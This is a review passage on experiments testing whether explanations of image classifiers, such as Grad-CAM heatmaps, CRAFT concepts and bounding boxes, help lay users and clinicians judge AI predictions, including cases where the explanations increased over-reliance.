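Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class probability as high as possible. On ImageNet, neither it nor Grad-CAM helped people judge predictions significantly better than the map that ignored the classifier. The similar images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but they made people worse at judging predictions of dog breeds.

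The classifier got two thirds of the images in the pool wrong, half of those because the researchers had altered the pixels to fool it. To estimate the effect in ordinary use, Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every prediction above a fixed confidence was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.79%, and those with the best heatmap reached 88.77%. This seems to be a real benefit, though part of it may come from the mix of cases. Except for those with the conspicuous-object map, people with explanations generally accepted more predictions, which raises accuracy when most predictions are right.

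Nguyen and colleagues found that people shown confidence scores or heatmaps did worse on dog breeds than the automatic rule, scoring 76.45% against its 81.14%. They suggest that lay people know too little about breeds to correct the classifier. On the altered dog photographs, adding any explanation tended to make people agree with wrong predictions. The heatmaps often covered a large part of the dog without highlighting a feature that would identify the breed.

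Nguyen and colleagues tried SHAP, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients in a pilot, but left all three out of the main experiment because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The pilot doesn't rule out every version of SHAP, since a map of superpixels would be less noisy than one of single pixels, but it suggests that people may not benefit from pixel-level detail.

Localisation scores could not replace user studies. The correlation between a heatmap's overlap with the object and the accuracy of the people who used it was at most 0.22. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between localisation and people's confidence in the prediction.

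### Learning to predict the classifier

Someone who knows that a classifier calls any dog in the snow a wolf also knows when to doubt its predictions. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations teach people rules like this. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions, some with explanation maps and others without. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images. Nobody saw maps during this test, so participants couldn't read the answer off them. Another group trained with maps of what catches the eye in a picture, which contain no information about the classifier.

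The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. In the first task, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that differ in details such as veins and edges. The third used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. The score is people's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, and an asterisk marks a significant improvement:

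| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for huskies and wolves, where it raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. A coarse map is enough to show that a classifier relies on snow. For the leaves, where the evidence is fine-grained, only pixel-level methods had a significant benefit. This fits the idea that coarse and fine maps suit different tasks, although Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients scored almost the same, at 1.10 and 1.11. The study did not test SHAP, and no participant saw two kinds of map.

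None of the maps helped people on the fox task. To check whether unfaithful maps were the cause, Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness score with its result on a deletion test, which is meant to measure faithfulness. Faithfulness didn't explain the failure. Across the tasks, its relation to usefulness was weak and possibly inverse, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. They call this "rather alarming" for a field that uses such tests to choose its methods. However, the deletion test may be at fault, since it has its own biases, and six methods are few for estimating a correlation.

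The maps' complexity was no better as a general explanation. The researchers estimated it from how well each map compresses as a JPEG. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive.

### From where to what

Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map marks the ears of both foxes, the participant still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their size, their shape or the colour of the fur. Colin and colleagues found that the more alike the marked regions of the two classes looked, the less useful the maps were.

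The hypothesis is plausible, and it applies to SHAP maps of pixels too. But the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways. The classifier often got the fox pair wrong, and its errors may not have followed any rule that people could learn from 15 examples.

CRAFT (concept recursive activation factorization), the concept-based method in Fel's thesis, tries to supply the missing "what". It collects activations from many images in a table $A$, with one row per image patch, and approximates the table by a product of two smaller ones without negative numbers:

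$$A\approx UW$$

Each row of $W$ is a pattern of activations, which CRAFT treats as a concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept a patch contains. Suppose three patches have the activations (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 3) and (0, 0, 6). The concepts (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3) reproduce them exactly. The first patch contains two units of the first concept, the second contains one unit of each, and the third contains two units of the second. A person can look at the patches that contain the most of a concept and try to name it, perhaps as "large ears". CRAFT can also split a concept into narrower ones.

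CRAFT ranks the concepts by varying their amounts and calculating Sobol indices, which measure how much of the resulting variation in the output involves each concept. These indices have no sign, so a concept that counts against "kit fox" can rank as high as one that supports it. Fel argues that this step of concept methods is implicitly an attribution method applied to concepts instead of pixels. SHAP values do have a sign, and in principle one could compute them for the concepts instead, much as LIFT-CAM estimates them for feature maps.

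It is less certain whether concepts help people. Göller and colleagues found that CRAFT's explanations stayed highly complex in every network at every stage of training. Concepts are also useful only if people can recognise them. Colin and colleagues cite an experiment on synthetic images in which neither concepts nor counterfactual examples helped people identify what biased a model. Counterfactual examples show how an image would have to change to get a different prediction. However, TCAV, which tests concepts that the user chooses, led people to reject a faulty model after they had been warned about shortcuts.

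Fel also considers the possibility that explanations fail to help because the networks use evidence that people would never think of. Training networks to imitate human explanations changed their strategies and made them more accurate. Such training may also make ordinary heatmaps easier to interpret, since the marked region would be more likely to contain what a person would look for.

### Clinicians

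Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They report that heatmaps and other attributions more often improved clinicians' opinions, while the effect on decisions was less clear. Several studies linked example-based and concept-based explanations to improvements in both opinions and decisions. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias.

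Explanations do not reliably improve performance. Among 13 studies in the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, they improved performance in five, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. This count treats small and large effects alike.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports one of the clearer benefits. Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with help from an AI that either did or didn't explain its predictions. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms, with accuracy on X-rays without lesions at about 77% with explanations and 68% without. The explanations may have helped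 radiologists reject the AI's false alarms, but these averages don't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

A randomised experiment with 220 US physicians in 2022 did separate them. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was correct for six and wrong for two. One group saw a box around the region that supposedly informed the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. The results were:

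| | Box | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses, correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnoses, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes saved time and led to better diagnoses when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. Physicians accepted the advice faster when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was right, which suggests the boxes worked partly by making people check less. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how confident physicians were or how useful they found the advice, so asking them would not have revealed these effects.

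Radiologists had drawn the boxes by hand, so the boxes were tidier than Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not come from a network. Nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment compares two explanations but can't show that either is better than none.

Similar differences appear with explanations in words. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with explanations from a language model in different formats. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions, possibly because they check a familiar format less carefully.

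Smaller studies can produce much more favorable results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about 25%. But they always saw the images without heatmaps first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the images a second time. Showing half of the images with heatmaps first would have separated the two effects.

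### Differences between users

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI and no explanations. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An explanation would have to overcome an effect of this size for people to rely on the AI appropriately.

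Experts can also rely on a model too little. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI's suggestion matched it, and less likely to correct a mistake.

In the experiment with 220 physicians, the benefit of a box depended on the doctor's expertise and the confidence the AI displayed. When the advice was correct, boxes improved the diagnoses of doctors from other specialties only if the AI's confidence was high, and those of radiologists only if it was low. A test on one group is therefore a poor guide to how another will respond. Perhaps the radiologists needed no help when the AI was confident but wanted to see the evidence when its confidence was low.

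Knowing how the methods work may not help much either. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet task with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who used similar training images were right 76.67% of the time. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.00% of the time, compared with 72.58% for lay users of Grad-CAM. Five people are too few to conclude that researchers do worse, but nothing here suggests that the heatmaps helped them more.

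Clinicians may also want a different kind of explanation than developers do. Elangovan and Ting cite research in which clinicians found that Shapley-based attributions did not match clinical reasoning. An attribution might give a patch of lung a value of +0.2, while a doctor thinks in terms of findings such as fluid or a nodule. But matching the doctor's reasoning does not guarantee trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the explanations named features that dermatologists use. When clinicians and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between clinicians' trust and the overlap between their reasons and the AI's was only 0.087.

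An explanation can help lay people even when the prediction is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* describes cases in which a person and the AI were both wrong about a radiology report, but the person switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation. The explanation apparently made these people reconsider, whereas the boxes encouraged quick agreement.

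### Several explanations together

None of these experiments compares a Grad-CAM heatmap with the same heatmap plus SHAP values, so they can't show whether adding SHAP values improves people's decisions. The closest is an experiment by Shen and Huang, which Kim and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both describe. People tried to identify the wrong label that a classifier had given, either with Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation and SmoothGrad maps shown together or with no maps. Because everyone saw all three maps or none, the experiment can't show whether three maps help more than one.

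*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* looks closer, since the people reading the X-rays saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and a number together, but the number was the prediction score for the whole X-ray, not each region's contribution. The readers always got both, and the researchers didn't formally measure trust.

Different explanations may reveal different errors. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, radiologists said that one type of explanation let them check individual lesions but not the logic of the classification. Another explained more and inspired the most trust, but took more mental effort. Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining heatmaps with similar training images, which would add a different kind of evidence instead of a second map.

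A direct test would need four groups of people, all shown the prediction and its confidence. One group would also see a Grad-CAM map, one would see SHAP values for regions, one would see both, and one would see neither. The main result would be how much the group shown both outperforms the better of the two groups shown only one, measured separately for correct and wrong predictions.

Such a test would have to be large. Suppose people reject 25% of wrong predictions with one map and 30% with two. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would have to make about 1,250 decisions about wrong predictions. The 2022 experiment had 429 in total. If every physician saw two wrong predictions, as in that experiment, each group would need more than 600 physicians. Showing each participant more wrong predictions would reduce the number of people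 needed but could make them more suspicious than they would be in a hospital.
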